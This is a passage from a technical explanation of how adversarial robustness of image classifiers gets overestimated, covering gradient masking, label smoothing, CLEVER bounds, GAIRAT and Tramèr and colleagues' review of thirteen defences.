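can change the answer, as long as that distance lies within the region where the curvature limit holds. With a margin of 4, a gradient of 10 and a curvature of 100, this is (−10 + 30)/100 = 0.2. Suppose that training cuts the gradient to 2 but raises the curvature to 400. The first-order estimate of the distance improves from 4/10 = 0.4 to 4/2 = 2, while the safe distance falls to about 0.14. If the margin really does bend downwards that sharply in some direction, an attack succeeds just beyond 0.14. The two robust Swin-B networks described earlier also differed mainly away from the clean images.

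The local gradient can even point away from the nearest error. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a single input at 0, which the attacker can move by up to 2 in either direction. Near 0, moving right lowers the correct class's score quickly and the wrong class's score slowly. An attack that tries to shrink the difference between the two scores therefore moves right and ends at +2, where the network is still correct, and misses the error at −2.

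Ma and colleagues found this problem in six of 17 defences that use adversarial training. On those six, an attack that began by working on the two scores separately lowered robust accuracy by at least two points more than the best existing single attack did. Ma and colleagues attribute much of the problem to label smoothing.

They also propose a warning sign, the gradient imbalance ratio. It covers only the pixels where the two scores' gradients point in opposite directions, and compares the total gradient where one score's gradient is larger with the total where the other's is larger. Totals of 8 and 2 give a ratio of 4. A high ratio suggests the attack may be moving in the wrong direction, but it can't predict how much the network's robustness has been overestimated.

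Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, deliberately produced false robustness. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step attacks that began with a large random step, and varied only the amount of label smoothing. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 0% to about 75%. They argue that smoothing flattens the loss near the training images but leaves adversarial examples further away. The effect was much smaller when they trained on ten-step attacks.

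Measuring the proxy at points throughout the allowed region, including those on the way to images that fool another network, would catch many of these cases. Naseer and colleagues use a second network to steer the attack so it can leave the flat area.

### Averages that hide the worst case

An average over images can hide many wrong individual values. The CLEVER score is meant to be a lower bound on the distance an attack needs to succeed. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the average score for the least likely class was 0.524 in the ℓ2 norm, below the average attack distance of 0.628. But for 25% of the images, the score was higher than the distance at which the attack had succeeded, so the bound was wrong. Weng and colleagues say that the excess was fairly small.

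Averaging over directions can hide much more. In the toy linear classifier, an attack moved the score about ten times as far as random noise of the same size. For a CIFAR-10 image whose gradient has the same size at all 3,072 pixel values, the ratio of attack to noise is √3,072, or about 55. A network can therefore be very stable under noise and still fail under an attack of the same size per pixel.

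Two of the defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* use stability under noise to detect attacks. One compares an image's class scores with those of a noisy copy, on the assumption that an attacked image's scores will shift unusually far. But many standard attacks produce images whose scores shift more or less than those of natural images. Tramèr and colleagues searched for attacked images whose scores behave like those of natural ones, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. The other defence also checks how far an image is from its nearest adversarial example, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to below 1% without triggering the detector.

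In both cases the designers had measured how typical attacked images behave. Testing such a defence means searching for an image that passes the detector and is still misclassified.

### Fixing one weakness and leaving a cheaper one

An attacker needs only the easiest way to cause an error. Suppose an image of a dog is 0.10 from the boundary with "cat" and 0.12 from the boundary with "fox". A penalty on confusion with cats moves the "cat" boundary out to 0.50, but training also brings the "fox" boundary in to 0.08. The distance to the "cat" boundary is now five times as large, but the smallest successful perturbation has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.08.

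This kind of trade may have occurred with GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images near the decision boundary and less to those that seem safe. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, attacked GAIRAT with PGD, multiplying the model's scores by 10 in the attack's loss. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD.

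| Training | Clean | Usual scale | Scores × 10 | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 86.62 | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.73 |
| GAIRAT | 85.49 | 53.76 | 43.89 | 43.89 |

GAIRAT leads by seven points under the usual attack but trails by three when each network faces the more damaging one. Hitaj and colleagues attribute this to the reweighting, which biases the network towards some images and subtly masks its gradients. Using 200 smaller PGD steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer attack of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. The result could equally reflect rescaling or a trade of one weakness for another, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

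Another defence in the review by Tramèr and colleagues penalises agreement within a group of networks, on the theory that diverse networks won't all make the same mistake. But even when networks differ in their ordinary predictions, the same perturbation can still fool the group. The original tests used ten small attack steps and gave 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. Larger steps reduced accuracy to 26%, and more steps reduced it to 10%. Repeated runs and a further attack reduced it to zero.

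To detect a trade-off like this, an evaluator has to let the attack choose freely among the wrong classes, losses and starting points, and record the worst result for each image. The baseline has to be tested the same way, or a defence can appear stronger only because it was designed around the attack used in the comparison.

### Thirteen defences

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from recent papers at three leading conferences, to cover a range of ideas. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues still substantially lowered the accuracy of every defence. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams responded and confirmed the results. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 figures, in per cent, with both accuracies in each row measured at the same budget.

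| Defence | Original robust accuracy | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the largest activations in each layer | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Majority vote of networks trained on different groupings of the classes | 57 | 5 |
| Reject an image if a detector for the predicted class objects | 30 | 11 |
| Choose the class whose detector responds most strongly | 55 | 37 |
| Blend the image with others before classifying it | 57 | 43.9 |

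The last two defences keep considerable accuracy because they include adversarial training. The blended version's accuracy is close to the 42.5% of its adversarially trained baseline, so blending added almost nothing. Keeping only the largest activations made the other network less robust than one with adversarial training alone. Its sudden jumps between sets of active units had hidden the gradients.

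The review's most general finding is that attacks also rely on proxies. An attack maximises a loss, but in many of the original evaluations a higher loss did not reliably bring the attack closer to success. For example, the original attacks on the defence with one detector per class tried to fool all the detectors at once, although they only needed to fool the one for the predicted class. Even a perfect optimiser could have maximised that loss and missed an easy attack.

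Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They conclude that researchers had applied existing methods poorly. No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and they warn against reusing these attacks as templates, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack had also been run on four of the thirteen, and it only partially succeeded against two that the tailored attacks broke completely.
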